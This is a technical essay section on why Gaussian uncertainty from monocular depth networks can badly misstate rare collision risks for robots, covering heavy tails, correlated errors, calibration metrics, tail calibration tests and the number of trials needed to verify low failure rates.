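A bias moves the whole distribution. For the pixel with μ = 4 m and σ = 0.4 m, the Gaussian conversion gives a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ that the true depth is below 2 m. If the network places such surfaces 0.4 m too far away on average, their true depths centre on 3.6 m. With the same scatter of 0.4 m, the probability rises 110-fold to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Real biases can be much larger. Sudhakar and colleagues mention images from ScanNet, an indoor dataset, on which the accuracy of Depth Anything V2 drops to zero. Independent errors around a correct mean would almost never make every pixel in an image wrong, so the pixels in each scene must have shared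 an error.

The assumption of a single symmetric peak fails at the edges of objects. A pixel there may show either a post at 2 m or the wall behind it at 6 m. If both are equally likely, the correct mean is 4 m and the correct standard deviation is 2 m, but no surface is near 4 m. *Modeling Depth Ambiguity* (2026) describes such pixels with a weighted mixture of distributions, one for each possible depth.

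A small second peak can dominate the result. Suppose the pixel shows a wall at 4.07 m with probability 96.8% and a post at 1.8 m with probability 3.2%. The mean is 4 m and the standard deviation is 0.4 m, as in the example, but the probability of a depth below 2 m is 3.2%.

### Heavy-tailed residuals from Gaussian errors

The assumptions about the size of σ and about the tails are easy to confuse, because a histogram of residuals can have heavy tails even when every measurement satisfies both. Suppose that 90% of pixels show nearby surfaces with σ = 0.1 m, that the other 10% show distant ones with σ = 1 m, and that each residual is Gaussian with its own σ. The pooled residuals have a standard deviation of 0.33 m, and 3.2% of them are more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian. The Gaussian conversion is still correct for every pixel, because each residual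 divided by its own σ follows a standard Gaussian.

*Theory of Financial Risk*, a textbook on the statistics of market prices, gives a formula for this effect. Excess kurtosis is a measure of tail weight that is zero for a Gaussian and 3 for a Laplace distribution. For a pool of Gaussians with different standard deviations and the same mean, it equals

3 · (⟨σ⁴⟩ / ⟨σ²⟩² − 1),

where the angle brackets denote averages over the pool. The result is never negative, and it is zero only if σ is the same for every member. For the nearby and distant pixels above it is 22.

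Error sizes vary a great deal in practice. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, tested a navigation system that searches simulated buildings for an object. The system got its distances from the network Depth Anything 3 instead of a depth sensor. The relative depth error was 6.7% in the median frame but 18.3% at the 90th percentile. The error also varied within frames. Huang and colleagues checked whether each pixel had a reasonable confidence and agreed with the previous view. In the median frame, 99.96% of the pixels that passed both checks were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, compared with 76.3% of those that conflicted with the previous view.

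The Gaussian conversion fails if σ does not follow this variation. Suppose the network outputs σ = 0.33 m for every pixel, near or distant. The average squared standardised residual is still 1, so σ looks correct overall. But σ is 3.3 times too large for the nearby pixels and three times too small for the distant ones, and the standardised residuals have the same heavy tails as the raw ones.

A heavy tail in z can therefore result from many local scale errors that cancel on average. In *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, Kim and Huang (2026) separate an overall factor from errors in σ that vary from pixel to pixel. Multiplying every σ by a constant can correct an overall factor, such as the 1.94 they measured for MonoProb, but not the variation between pixels.

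In *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, Pernot (2024) compared raw and standardised residuals in nine machine-learning datasets of physical and chemical properties, not depth. The uncertainties had already been calibrated. Pernot fitted the squared residuals with the distribution they would have if the residuals followed a Student-t. Each fit gives a number of degrees of freedom, which is lower for heavier tails.

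In six datasets, dividing the residuals by σ raised the degrees of freedom by 60% or more, for example from 2.2 to 7.9 and from 2.7 to 8.2, so σ explained part of the heavy tail. In the other three, σ explained almost none of it, and the standardised residuals had only 2.7, 0.9 and 3.7 degrees of freedom (the fit with 0.9 was poor). An engineer who sees heavy tails in raw depth residuals therefore cannot tell whether the Gaussian conversion is unreliable without first dividing them by σ.

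### The Student-t as a Gaussian of uncertain variance

The Student-t distribution follows directly from a Gaussian whose variance σ does not fully capture. Let the residual e be Gaussian with variance w²/λ, where w is a fixed width and λ varies between pixels in a way that the network cannot see. If λ has a gamma distribution with mean 1, its density is proportional to λ^(ν/2 − 1) · exp(−νλ/2), and a smaller ν means that λ varies more. The density of e is the average of the Gaussians over λ:

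p(e) ∝ ∫₀^∞ λ^(1/2) exp(−λe²/(2w²)) · λ^(ν/2 − 1) exp(−νλ/2) dλ.

The two powers of λ combine, as do the two exponentials, which leaves the standard integral ∫ λ^(a−1) exp(−bλ) dλ = Γ(a)/bᵃ with a = (ν + 1)/2 and b = (ν + e²/w²)/2. Dropping the constants gives

p(e) ∝ (1 + e²/(νw²))^(−(ν + 1)/2),

which is a Student-t with ν degrees of freedom. The exponential decay of the Gaussian has become a power law.

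*A Robust BGe Score for Gaussian Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2026) uses the same construction to make a statistical method less sensitive to outliers. It gives the variance as w²ν/(ν − 2) for ν above 2, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian as ν goes to infinity. The width w is therefore smaller than the standard deviation, which is √3 · w at ν = 3, so treating w as σ there understates the standard deviation by 42%. Evidential regression similarly averages over an unknown variance, but its network predicts the degrees of freedom for each pixel.

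The construction also shows what three degrees of freedom would mean for a depth network whose σ² is correct on average. The actual standard deviation would be smaller than the predicted one for 80% of pixels, and more than three times as large for about 1%. A network could plausibly behave like this if it usually overestimates its errors slightly and occasionally underestimates them badly on a hard pixel. The gamma distribution is convenient because it makes the integral easy, but a different distribution for λ would give a different tail. Pernot found that the raw errors in the nine datasets did not have the degrees of freedom that this model predicts from the spread of the variances, so either the errors were not Gaussian given their σ or the calibration was faulty.

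### Tail probabilities at equal variance

To isolate the effect of the tails, we can compare distributions that have the same mean and variance. With standard deviation 1, the Student-t with three degrees of freedom has the density 2/(π(1 + x²)²). Integrating it from −k to k and subtracting the result from 1 gives

P(|error| > kσ) = 1 − (2/π) · [k/(1 + k²) + arctan k].

For a Laplace distribution the probability is exp(−√2 · k), and for a Gaussian it is 1 − erf(k/√2).

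| Error larger than | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Student-t divided by Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.317 | 0.243 | 0.182 | 0.57 |
| 2σ | 0.0455 | 0.0591 | 0.0405 | 0.89 |
| 3σ | 0.0027 | 0.0144 | 0.0138 | 5.1 |
| 4σ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0035 | 0.0062 | 97 |
| 5σ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00085 | 0.0032 | 5,650 |
| 6σ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00021 | 0.0019 | 964,000 |

If the errors follow the Student-t distribution, the Gaussian conversion overstates the probability of failure for limits below 2.1σ and understates it for limits above. For the Laplace distribution, the crossover is at 1.7σ. Both crossovers occur because these distributions have the same variance as the Gaussian. A few very large errors account for much of that variance, so the remaining errors must be smaller than a Gaussian's.

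This can mislead an evaluator who checks only typical errors. An interval of ±1σ should contain 68% of the true depths if errors are Gaussian, but under the Student-t it contains 82%. The evaluator may conclude that σ is too large and shrink it, which makes the error in the tail even worse. Kim and Huang measure the size of σ in two ways. One divides the median of |error|/σ by 0.6745, its value for a Gaussian, and the other divides the root-mean-square error by the root-mean-square σ. For Student-t errors with a perfectly correct variance, the first gives 0.65 and the second gives 1. Kim and Huang warn that the second can be unreliable when tails are heavy, because a few errors determine its value.

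The table also shows that moderate errors reveal little about the tail. The Laplace and the Student-t differ by only 4% at 3σ but by a factor of nine at 6σ. Satellite positioning errors follow a similar pattern. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes errors that may look Gaussian near the center but are more frequent than a Gaussian implies beyond two or three standard deviations. Real measurements of this kind also tend to be biased, asymmetric and multi-peaked, so they can violate all the assumptions together.

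The usual measures of depth quality do not show which error distribution is right. Bergkvist and colleagues found that their Gaussian, log-normal and Student-t networks performed similarly on relative error, root-mean-square error and the ranking of pixels by uncertainty. Yet the probabilities of a 5σ error under these distributions differ by factors of thousands.

### The 4 m pixel with other errors

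Replacing the Gaussian in the running example changes the two failure probabilities by very different amounts. The network still predicts μ = 4 m and σ = 0.4 m. In the third row of the table, one measurement in twenty has three times the usual standard deviation. The total variance is unchanged, so the usual standard deviation is 0.34 m and the larger one is 1.01 m. In the last row, the errors are Gaussian, but their true standard deviation is twice the predicted one.

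| Actual error distribution | Error above 1 m | True depth below 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 0.4 m | 1.2% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Laplace, 0.4 m | 2.9% | 0.0004 |
| One in twenty three times as large, 0.4 m overall | 1.9% | 0.0012 |
| Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, 0.4 m | 2.3% | 0.0016 |
| Gaussian, 0.8 m | 21% | 0.0062 |

Heavy tails roughly double the probability of an error above 1 m, which is only 2.5σ away, so they cause little error when an evaluator uses the Gaussian conversion to judge whether predictions are within 25%. But they raise the probability of a depth below 2 m, which is 5σ away, by a factor of 1,500 to 5,700. For the Student-t, about an eighth of this probability falls on negative depths, which are impossible, but excluding them would hardly change the comparison.

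The mixture in the third row has no power-law tail. Far enough out, it falls off like a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.01 m instead of 0.4 m. A depth of 2 m is about two of these larger standard deviations from the prediction, and the 5% of difficult measurements account for almost all of the 0.0012 probability. An engineer who worries about a collision at this distance therefore needs to know how often a pixel is three times harder than σ indicates. The form of the tail farther out hardly matters.

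A scale error can do more harm than heavy tails. If the true standard deviation is 0.8 m, the probability of a depth below 2 m is 0.0062, nearly four times the figure for the Student-t, and an error above 1 m becomes 17 times as likely as predicted. The order reverses beyond about 6.3 predicted standard deviations, because the Gaussian eventually falls below any power law. For a safe distance of 1 m, which is 7.5 predicted standard deviations away, doubling σ gives 0.00009 and the Student-t gives 0.0005.

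Both faults can occur together. If the errors follow the Student-t and their standard deviation is 0.8 m, the probability of a depth below 2 m is 1.1%. That is seven times the Student-t probability with the correct σ, whereas the same doubling of σ multiplied the Gaussian probability by more than 20,000. Heavy-tailed errors make the result less sensitive to σ because a power-law tail falls slowly with distance.

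Heavy tails also change the margins that a chance-constrained planner needs. Zhu and Alonso-Mora used a margin of 1.88σ for a 3% limit. Under the Student-t with the same variance, that margin gives a probability of 2.4%, so the Gaussian calculation is slightly cautious. For a limit of one in a million, the Gaussian margin is 4.75σ, but the Student-t gives a probability of 0.19% at that margin, which is 1,900 times the limit. Meeting the limit under the Student-t would take about 60σ, or 24 m for σ = 0.4 m. No indoor robot could keep such a margin, and nobody could verify that the errors follow a Student-t that far from the centre. A single depth measurement therefore can't meet a one-in-a-million target without other evidence about its largest errors.

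### Maximum entropy and convenience

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and *Theory of Financial Risk* shows that the Gaussian has the greatest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. Someone who knows only μ and σ can therefore argue for the Gaussian on the grounds that any other choice would add information they do not have.

But the distribution with the greatest entropy need not be the one that gives large errors the highest probability. Entropy is an average over the whole distribution, so rare events hardly affect it. According to the textbook, the entropy of a Laplace distribution is only 0.07 below that of a Gaussian with the same variance, and that of a Student-t with three degrees of freedom is 0.19 below. Yet a 5σ error is 1,500 times as likely under the Laplace as under the Gaussian, and 5,650 times as likely under the Student-t.

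The maximum-entropy distribution also depends on which quantities are held fixed. If the mean absolute error is fixed, which is the quantity a head with a Laplace loss estimates, the result is a Laplace distribution. If the mean and variance of log depth are fixed, the result is a log-normal distribution for depth. Maximum entropy gives no basis for choosing between these descriptions, although the choice between depth and log depth alone can greatly change a small probability.

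Another argument for the Gaussian is convenience, especially in a Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for combining successive noisy measurements into a running estimate. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) describes as beautiful the use of a Gaussian to represent the variables, "whether it is true or otherwise", because a mean and a covariance then specify the whole distribution. A robot that combines depth with other sensor readings therefore has a good reason to keep only μ and σ.

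The filter, however, does not need the Gaussian assumption. *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter* (Uhlmann and Julier, 2022) points out that Kalman's original derivation minimises the expected squared error using only means and covariances. For example, the average of two independent, unbiased measurements with σ = 0.4 m has a standard deviation of 0.28 m, whatever the shape of their errors. The covariance may also be deliberately too large, and it is then an upper bound on the expected squared error. Uhlmann and Julier call the filter optimal for any error distribution with a finite mean and variance, but this is strictly true only among filters that combine measurements linearly. With heavy-tailed errors, a filter that discounts outliers can do better.

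Uhlmann and Julier note that, without the Gaussian assumption, the filter does not give enough information to find the probability that its position estimate is within one metre of the truth. Ho and Lee later derived the same filter from Bayes' rule, with a full probability density in place of the mean and covariance. Their derivation does give such probabilities, but only if the errors are Gaussian and their statistics are known exactly, which Uhlmann and Julier consider unrealistic in almost any serious application. The filter's success therefore supports using μ and σ to combine measurements, but it is not evidence that the tail probability from the error function is correct.

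### The central limit theorem

*Everything you wanted to know about Data Analysis and Fitting* (2012) explains that the Gaussian has a special place in statistics mainly because of the central limit theorem. The sum of many independent quantities approaches a Gaussian if their variances are finite and none of them dominates. A depth error might therefore be close to Gaussian if it is the sum of many small, independent effects of lighting, texture and optics. The average error over many views or pixels might also be close to Gaussian, even if the individual errors are heavy-tailed.

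Errors in predicted depth are far from independent, so averaging several views removes little of the error. Huang and colleagues compared predicted and true depth in 14,426 observations of possible target objects. When the system saw the same target from two camera positions 0.18 to 0.5 m apart, the two errors had a correlation of 0.87. Averaging two errors with the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ multiplies the standard deviation by √((1 + ρ)/2). This reduces the standard deviation by 29% if the errors are independent, but by only 3% at ρ = 0.87. If every pair of views had this correlation, the factor could never fall below √0.87 = 0.93, so averaging any number of views would reduce the standard deviation by at most 7%.

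Most of the shared error is in the overall scale of the scene. Huang and colleagues found that, in the median frame, a single factor multiplying the whole depth map accounts for 72% of the error. The theorem excludes errors with one large common cause like this. Their system therefore replaces its estimate of the target's position with the latest observation instead of averaging observations. Approaching the target works better than averaging, because the median error on the target's surface falls from 18 cm at a distance of 3.5–4 m to 3.8 cm at 0.5–1 m.

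These measurements come from one depth model in simulated buildings. The model receives up to five earlier images along with the current one, so neighbouring predictions share some of their inputs, which may raise the correlation. The correlation could be lower for a network that sees only one image at a time, but full independence is unlikely because the network would still have to infer the scale of the scene from similar views of the same objects.

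Some networks model the shared error explicitly. *Scalix* (2026), a system that maps its surroundings with one camera, predicts one uncertainty for the global scale and an independent one for each pixel. Suppose the standard deviation is 8% for the scale error and 0.24 m for each pixel's independent error. For a wall at 4 m, the scale contributes 0.32 m, and the total is √(0.32² + 0.24²) = 0.40 m. Averaging 1,000 pixels of the wall nearly eliminates the independent part but leaves the 0.32 m from the scale. If scale errors are heavy-tailed, the error of the average will be too.

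### Slow convergence in the tails

Even with independent errors, the central limit theorem is a poor guide to rare events. Cramér (2018), in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, a translation of a 1938 paper, explains that the theorem concerns the probability of exceeding a fixed number x of standard deviations as the number of terms n grows. It ensures that the difference between the true probability and the Gaussian one becomes small, but the true probability can still be many times the Gaussian one. A difference of 0.001 is negligible when the probability is 0.3, but it is 3,500 times the Gaussian probability of being more than 5σ below the mean.

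Cramér, who needed such probabilities for insurance, therefore studied the ratio of the true tail probability to the Gaussian one. He required the average of exp(hZ) to be finite for small positive and negative h, where Z is a single term of the sum. Laplace errors meet this condition, but Student-t errors do not, because their power-law tails fall too slowly to offset the exponential. When the condition holds, the logarithm of the ratio grows roughly in proportion to x³/√n. The Gaussian is then accurate only while x is small compared with n^(1/6), which is 2.2 for a hundred terms and 10 for a million. For symmetric errors, this limit rises to n^(1/4).

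*Tails of probability density for sums of random independent variables* shows that the outermost tail of a finite sum of independent errors is Gaussian only if every term is Gaussian. Otherwise, it may fall off more slowly or faster than a Gaussian. For example, the sum of 12 independent errors, each spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 m, has a standard deviation of 1 m but can never exceed 6 m, so the Gaussian conversion overstates the risk of such an error.

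How much averaging helps depends on the tails of the individual errors. Consider the probability that the average of 100 independent errors falls more than five of its own standard deviations below zero. If the individual errors are Laplace, this probability is about 1.9 times the Gaussian value, down from 1,500 times for a single error. If they follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is still about 800 times the Gaussian value.

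When a sum of heavy-tailed errors is very large, it usually contains one enormous term rather than many moderately large ones. The probability that the sum exceeds a distant limit is therefore close to n times the probability that a single term does. For a Student-t with three degrees of freedom, the probability of exceeding a fixed, large number of the sum's standard deviations shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. *Theory of Financial Risk* shows that this power law takes over from the Gaussian at roughly √(log n) standard deviations. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes the outward movement of this point as n grows as "excruciatingly slow". For a million terms, the Gaussian is acceptable only up to three or four standard deviations. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) adds that people often mistake this Student-t for a Gaussian because its variance is finite. If the limit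 is at 5σ, the average of a million such independent errors would still exceed it about nine times as often as a Gaussian predicts.

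## Testing the assumption on recorded errors

An engineer can check the Gaussian conversion for a particular network by recording true depths in the conditions of use and computing the standardised residuals of its predictions. The next steps are to estimate the residuals' scale, plot their quantiles against a Gaussian's, compare coverage at several levels, and count failures at the threshold that defines them. Estimating the scale early makes it easier to tell whether later discrepancies come from the size of σ or the shape of the tails.

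### Recording true depths

The recordings should be made with the robot's camera, in the places and lighting and at the speeds it will encounter, and should show scenes that were not in the network's training data. Laser scanners used to measure the true depth often get no return from glass, mirrors or very dark objects, so the test omits those pixels even though the network may make its worst errors there.

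Errors in the measured depths can make the residuals look heavy-tailed. Suppose a network's errors are exactly Gaussian with σ = 0.4 m, but the scanner and camera are slightly misaligned. At the edge of a post, the recorded depth sometimes belongs to the wall 3 m behind it. If this happens at one pixel in a thousand, about 0.1% of the residuals exceed 5σ, compared with 0.00006% for a Gaussian. The engineer would wrongly attribute these large residuals to the network, and conclude that its errors have a slightly heavier tail than a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation.

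Small measurement errors matter where the network predicts a very small σ. A scanner error of 2 cm is negligible if σ is 0.4 m. But if σ is 1 cm, the residuals have a standard deviation of 2.2 cm even when σ is correct, so the standardised residuals are 2.2 times too large. Pooling these pixels with the others produces a heavy tail.

The engineer should therefore inspect the largest standardised residuals by hand or check them with a second instrument, because deleting them automatically would also remove the network's worst errors. Excluding all pixels near edges is safer because the rule does not depend on the size of the error, but the result then does not apply to those pixels.

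### Estimating the scale

The mean of the standardised residuals should be close to zero, and a clear departure from zero indicates bias. For the size of σ, the engineer can use the two estimates of Kim and Huang mentioned earlier:

r_med = median(|error|/σ) / 0.6745,

r_rms = root-mean-square error / root-mean-square σ.

If the errors are Gaussian, both estimates are 1 when σ is correct and 2 when every σ is half its correct value. When σ is wrong for only some pixels, the estimates can differ greatly. Suppose that 90% of pixels show nearby surfaces with σ = 0.1 m and 10% show distant ones with σ = 1 m. The distant σ is correct, but the true standard deviation of the nearby errors is 0.3 m. Then r_med is 2.67, while r_rms is only 1.29 because the distant pixels dominate both of its averages. A robot that relied on r_rms would underestimate its risk of hitting nearby obstacles.

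The second estimate also does not depend on which σ belongs to which error. Shuffling the predicted standard deviations among the pixels would leave r_rms unchanged, even though each σ would then be useless. A third estimate, the mean of z², divides each error by its own σ before averaging. It should equal 1, and in the example it is 8.2.

Pernot compared tests based on r_rms and the mean of z² on the nine physical and chemical datasets described earlier. σ passed a test if the statistic's correct value lay within a 95% confidence interval, which Pernot computed by repeatedly resampling the data (bootstrapping). The tests disagreed on five of the nine datasets: σ passed only the r_rms test on three and only the mean of z² test on two. The tests agreed on only 14 of 33 further datasets of material properties.

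To find out which test to trust, Pernot simulated datasets of 5,000 errors with a correct σ, so each test should have accepted about 95% of the datasets. When the errors were Gaussian but the predicted variances had a very heavy tail, the test based on r_rms accepted fewer than 80%, while the one based on the mean of z² still accepted 95%. When the standardised residuals had heavy tails, both tests became unreliable below about six degrees of freedom, and at 2.1 degrees of freedom they accepted only 65%.

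The bootstrap interval is too narrow because a few very large values determine the mean of z², and if a sample contains none of them, resampling cannot add them. With four or fewer degrees of freedom, z² has infinite variance, so the usual standard error of its mean does not exist. Pernot recommends using the mean of z² rather than r_rms, but advises against relying on it when a robust measure of the skewness of z² exceeds 0.8. This measure compares the mean with the median and is about 0.64 for Gaussian errors.

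The median in r_med is much less sensitive to extreme errors, but the factor 0.6745 assumes a Gaussian, so r_med comes out too low for Student-t errors. An r_med well below the root-mean-square z is therefore a useful warning of heavy tails.

### Quantiles and coverage

A quantile plot shows the shape of the errors. The engineer sorts the n standardised residuals and plots the i-th smallest against the Gaussian quantile at probability (i − ½)/n. If the Gaussian conversion is right, the points lie close to a line through the origin with slope 1. A bias shifts the line, and a uniform scale error changes its slope.

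Heavy tails bend the plot away from a straight line. For a Student-t with three degrees of freedom and the correct variance, the 84th percentile of z is 0.69 instead of the Gaussian 1.00, the 99th is 2.62 instead of 2.33, and the 99.9th is 5.90 instead of 3.09. The lower left of the plot matters most for collisions because it contains the surfaces that were much nearer than predicted. But with 1,000 residuals, the outermost point on each side is a single measurement.

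Coverage summarises the same information as percentages. The table gives the expected coverage of intervals calculated from a Gaussian, for two faults.

| Stated coverage | Half-width of interval | σ too small, true value 1.5σ | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom, σ correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67σ | 34.7% | 67.3% |
| 80% | 1.28σ | 60.7% | 88.7% |
| 95% | 1.96σ | 80.9% | 95.7% |
| 99% | 2.58σ | 91.4% | 97.9% |
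| 99.9% | 3.29σ | 97.2% | 98.9% |

A σ that is too small lowers coverage at every level. Student-t errors raise coverage at the lower levels and reduce it at the higher ones, leaving it almost exactly right at 95%. Pernot (2024) uses this in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* to test the size of σ. Intervals of ±2σ contain close to 95% of Student-t errors with more than three degrees of freedom, so the tails have little effect on their coverage. The method could test 20% more datasets than the mean of z². But for the same reason, good coverage at 95%, the level evaluators most often report, is no evidence that the tails are Gaussian.

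In *Mamba time series forecasting with uncertainty propagation*, Pessoa, Campitelli and colleagues (2025) followed a similar procedure for forecasts of electricity consumption and road traffic. They compared histograms of the standardised residuals with a standard Gaussian, checked that the residuals' variance was near 1, and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical. About 95% of the true values were within two predicted standard deviations, and the divergence was of the order of 0.1. Neither result rules out heavy tails. The Student-t with three degrees of freedom would give similar coverage, and its divergence from a Gaussian of the same variance is only 0.19, the entropy gap given earlier.

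*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025) warns that correct overall coverage does not guarantee correct coverage at individual points. For example, if coverage is 99% for the distant half of the pixels and 91% for the nearby half, overall coverage is still 95%. The engineer should therefore repeat the check for different ranges of σ and depth, and for each scene. Deng and colleagues compute coverage at 11 levels from 10% to 99% and report the share of scenes in which coverage is within five percentage points of the stated level.

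### What the common scores miss

The area under the sparsification error curve depends only on how σ ranks the pixels, so it was 0.034 for MonoProb both before and after Kim and Huang corrected the overall scale of σ. This score can help an engineer decide which pixels to discard, but not estimate how probable a failure is.

MonoProb also introduces two scores, ARU and RMSU, which measure the distance between σ and the actual error at each pixel. Kim and Huang point out that both are lowest when σ is too small. This happens because the typical absolute error is smaller than the standard deviation. For Gaussian errors, the average distance between σ and |error| is smallest when σ is 0.67 times the true standard deviation, and the average squared distance is smallest at 0.80 times.

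For the expected calibration error, Sudhakar and colleagues group pixels into bins by confidence, the computed probability of an error within the 25% limit, and average the difference between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of pixels in bin b and n is the total.

An error in the probability of a rare event barely affects this average. Consider 100,000 invented measurements in two bins:

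| Measurements | Predicted probability of failure | Failures | Observed frequency | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.0001% | 80 | 0.1% | 0.0008 |
| 20,000 | 10% | 2,200 | 11% | 0.0020 |

The expected calibration error looks excellent at 0.0028, even though failures in the first bin are 1,000 times as frequent as predicted. The first bin adds less to the total than the harmless discrepancy in the second. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook introduction, suggests the maximum calibration error for risk-averse applications, so that a large error in one bin is not averaged away. The maximum does not help here because it is the 0.01 difference in the second bin. The engineer needs the ratio of observed to predicted failures, which is 1,000 in the first bin and 1.1 in the second.

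The expected calibration error is also hard to estimate. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the binned estimate depends on the number of bins and tends to be too high. If a bin contains 100 independent measurements whose true and predicted failure probabilities are all 10%, the observed frequency will differ from 10% by about 2.4 percentage points on average. These chance differences don't cancel because the estimate uses their absolute values, so even a perfect forecast appears miscalibrated. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) adds that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of this error without further assumptions.

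Quantile calibration does not require a fixed error limit. For each level q, the engineer finds the depth below which the Gaussian puts a share q of its probability, and counts the fraction of true depths below it. The quantile version of the expected calibration error is the average difference between this fraction and q. Equivalently, the engineer can compute the probability integral transform (PIT) values F(y), where F is the predicted cumulative distribution and y is each true depth. These values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

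Opposite errors can cancel in these curves. If σ is half the right size for half of the pixels and double the right size for the rest, the 68% intervals contain 38% of true depths in the first group and 95% in the second, or 67% overall. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, describe a case of exact cancellation, in which a forecaster puts half of the probability in the right place and shifts the other half left or right at random. Every forecast is biased, but the PIT values are uniform.

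*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) gives a more extreme example. It compared learned uncertainties with random ones on a synthetic problem, and after a standard correction of the quantiles, the two looked almost the same on the quantile curve. The paper's alternative, the expected normalised calibration error, sorts measurements into bins by σ and averages |r_rms − 1| over the bins. Random uncertainties score poorly because the actual error is about the same in every bin. The score also responds to an overall scale error, so Kim and Huang compare its values after correcting the scale. They use 20 bins with equal numbers of pixels, and a second set binned by true depth to check whether σ is right for both near and far surfaces. Heavy-tailed errors still make r_rms unreliable within each bin.

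The next table gives the expected values of several measures for four invented error distributions. In the last row, the errors are Gaussian with a correct σ, except that one in a thousand is 8σ.

| Errors | r_med | Root-mean-square z | Coverage of 95% interval | Quantile calibration error | Errors beyond 5σ, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95.0% | 0 | 0.6 |
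| Gaussian, σ half the right size | 2.00 | 2.00 | 67.3% | 0.102 | 12,400 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom, σ correct | 0.65 | 1.00 | 95.7% | 0.054 | 3,200 |
| Gaussian with one gross error in 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 94.9% | 0.0003 | 1,000 |

The quantile score is clearly above zero for the Student-t, but almost entirely because of the distribution's narrow centre. In the last row, 5σ errors are about 1,700 times as frequent as a Gaussian implies, yet every measure except the count of these errors is nearly perfect.

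### Calibration in the tail

Weather forecasters have a similar problem with heavy rain and storms and have developed tests for it. Allen and colleagues call a forecast "tail calibrated" if it gives the right frequency of extreme events and the right distribution of their severity. Their definition applies in the limit of ever more extreme thresholds. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition at a fixed threshold, which suits problems where the threshold is a safe distance.

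For a safe distance s, the engineer first divides the number of true depths below s by the sum of the predicted probabilities of a depth below s. This occurrence ratio should be close to 1, and a larger value means the system underestimates the probability of failure. The severity check uses only the failures, which are the cases where the true depth y is below s. For each failure, the engineer uses the predicted cumulative distribution F to compute F(y)/F(s), the predicted probability of a depth of y or less, given a depth below s. These values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

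For the pixel with μ = 4 m, σ = 0.4 m and s = 2 m, only 0.07% of failures have a true depth below 1.5 m under the Gaussian, compared with about half under the Student-t with three degrees of freedom. A handful of failures could therefore show that the Gaussian tail has the wrong shape.

Allen and colleagues tested one-day rain forecasts at 112 stations in central Europe, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations. They corrected the raw forecasts with two distributions, a logistic one and a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail. The logistic forecasts had an average score only about 1% better on a standard measure of accuracy, and both appeared reliable in ordinary checks. But at thresholds of 5 to 15 mm, the logistic forecasts were badly miscalibrated because their tails were too light. The extreme value forecasts were much better calibrated, although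 a formal test still rejected their severity distribution at 5 and 10 mm.

The near-tie in accuracy reflects a general limit of proper scoring rules. Allen and colleagues cite a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that, for any proper scoring rule, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. A good log-likelihood on test data therefore does not prove that the tail is correct. More flexible models do not necessarily solve the problem. Wessel and colleagues tried three classes of model for UK wind speeds, from simple parametric formulas to generative networks, and none was tail calibrated. Recent evaluations of AI weather models, such as *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), therefore check the tails separately.

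Pooling can hide errors here too. Suppose a system predicts a 1% failure probability for 10,000 measurements and 0.01% for another 10,000, which makes 101 expected failures. If 51 occur in the first group and 50 in the second, the occurrence ratio is 1, even though the second group fails 50 times as often as predicted. In *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, Shahroudi and Kull (2026) distinguish this average condition from a stronger one, in which the observed frequency must match the prediction among cases with the same predicted probability. They also simulated two groups of forecasts with the right frequency of extreme events but opposite errors elsewhere. The pooled PIT values were uniform, yet the forecasts were miscalibrated above the threshold by 6.5 percentage points on average.

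The engineer can look for such errors by computing the occurrence ratio separately for near and far surfaces, or for bright and dark scenes, but each group then contains few failures. In *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026) instead fit a smooth model of how the PIT values depend on the input. They describe the distribution of PIT values at each input with a simple parametric curve, because a fully flexible estimate would be unstable where data are scarce. They apply the method to Gaussian forecasts of hurricane intensity. The method makes better use of rare failures than grouping does, but its result in the far tail depends partly on the chosen curve.

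### How many trials the count needs

Suppose that an engineer observes no failures in n independent trials. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To support a claim that failures are rarer than one in a million, the engineer needs about three million trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million trials, and two raise it to 6.3 million. A robot that met an independent scene every ten seconds would need almost a year of continuous operation to complete three million trials.

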